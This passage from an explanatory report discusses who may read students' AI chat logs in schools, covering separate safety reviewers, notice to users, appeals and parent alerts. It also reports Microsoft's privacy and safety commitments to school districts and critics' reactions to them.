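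### Who reads the chats, and what users are told

A school can separate safety review from grading and discipline. A counsellor would read chats flagged for self-harm, and the student's teachers would not see them. This should reduce students' fear that a confused question will affect their grade. The German workplace study of managers' access to monitoring data supports this, but nobody appears to have tested separate reviewers for AI chats.

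Separation leaves the counsellor with less context than the teacher, who may know that a violent passage belongs to a creative writing assignment. The counsellor can ask about the assignment without sharing the chat. The school also has to decide whether a counsellor who comes across cheating should report it. If counsellors do, students will soon treat them like teachers.

Clear notice lets users make an informed choice, although it does not hide any conversations from reviewers. A useful notice explains who can read a chat, what causes someone to open it and how long the school or company keeps it. Users who know only that "chats may be monitored" may imagine that reviewers read far more than they do. The drawback of clear notice is that a determined rule-breaker learns when to switch to a phone. An organisation can limit this by keeping the exact flagging rules secret.

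For an appeal, the organisation must show the user what it flagged and have a second person read it. This exposes the chat further, but it can correct a mistake before the user is punished. Successful appeals also reveal some of the reviewers' errors, though many wrongly flagged users will never appeal.

Alerts to parents can describe the risk without quoting the chat. A message that mentioned only the risk of self-harm and where to get help might have prevented the outing in Durham, although parents may still press the child for details or ask to see the school's record. Parents who can't see the words also can't tell if the child was joking, so a trained person should read the conversation before the alert goes out. OpenAI notifies parents without giving them access to the chat, but in testing the notices failed to arrive for new accounts.

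### Microsoft's commitments to schools

Some of these ideas are entering school contracts. The American Federation of Teachers, a large teachers' union, drew up ten privacy and safety protections that districts can add to their agreements with Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet*, every American school district can do so from November 2026 without renegotiating existing contracts.

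Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that the terms prohibit Microsoft from training AI models on student data and require it to report data breaches within 72 hours. If Microsoft breaks the terms, schools can end the contract and seek damages. Education Week (2026) reports that the standard also gives students and customers control over how long their data is kept and requires extra review of tools that profile or track students. On 2 December, Microsoft published a plain-language guide for parents on how schools use its AI tools and what controls educators have.

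Keierleber reports that about two dozen districts have expressed interest in the terms. Kelly Clancy, the New York parent who campaigned for the city's pause on AI, called them "a giant nothingburger" that doesn't deal with AI's effects on children's well-being and learning. Amelia Vance, a student privacy lawyer, pointed out that the industry has led similar efforts before.

The main limitation for log review is that most of the reported terms restrict what Microsoft does with the data. They give districts a way to delete chats sooner and to explain the tools to families, but a district could sign them and still let every teacher read every conversation. To prevent that, it would need its own rules on who may open a student's chat and why.
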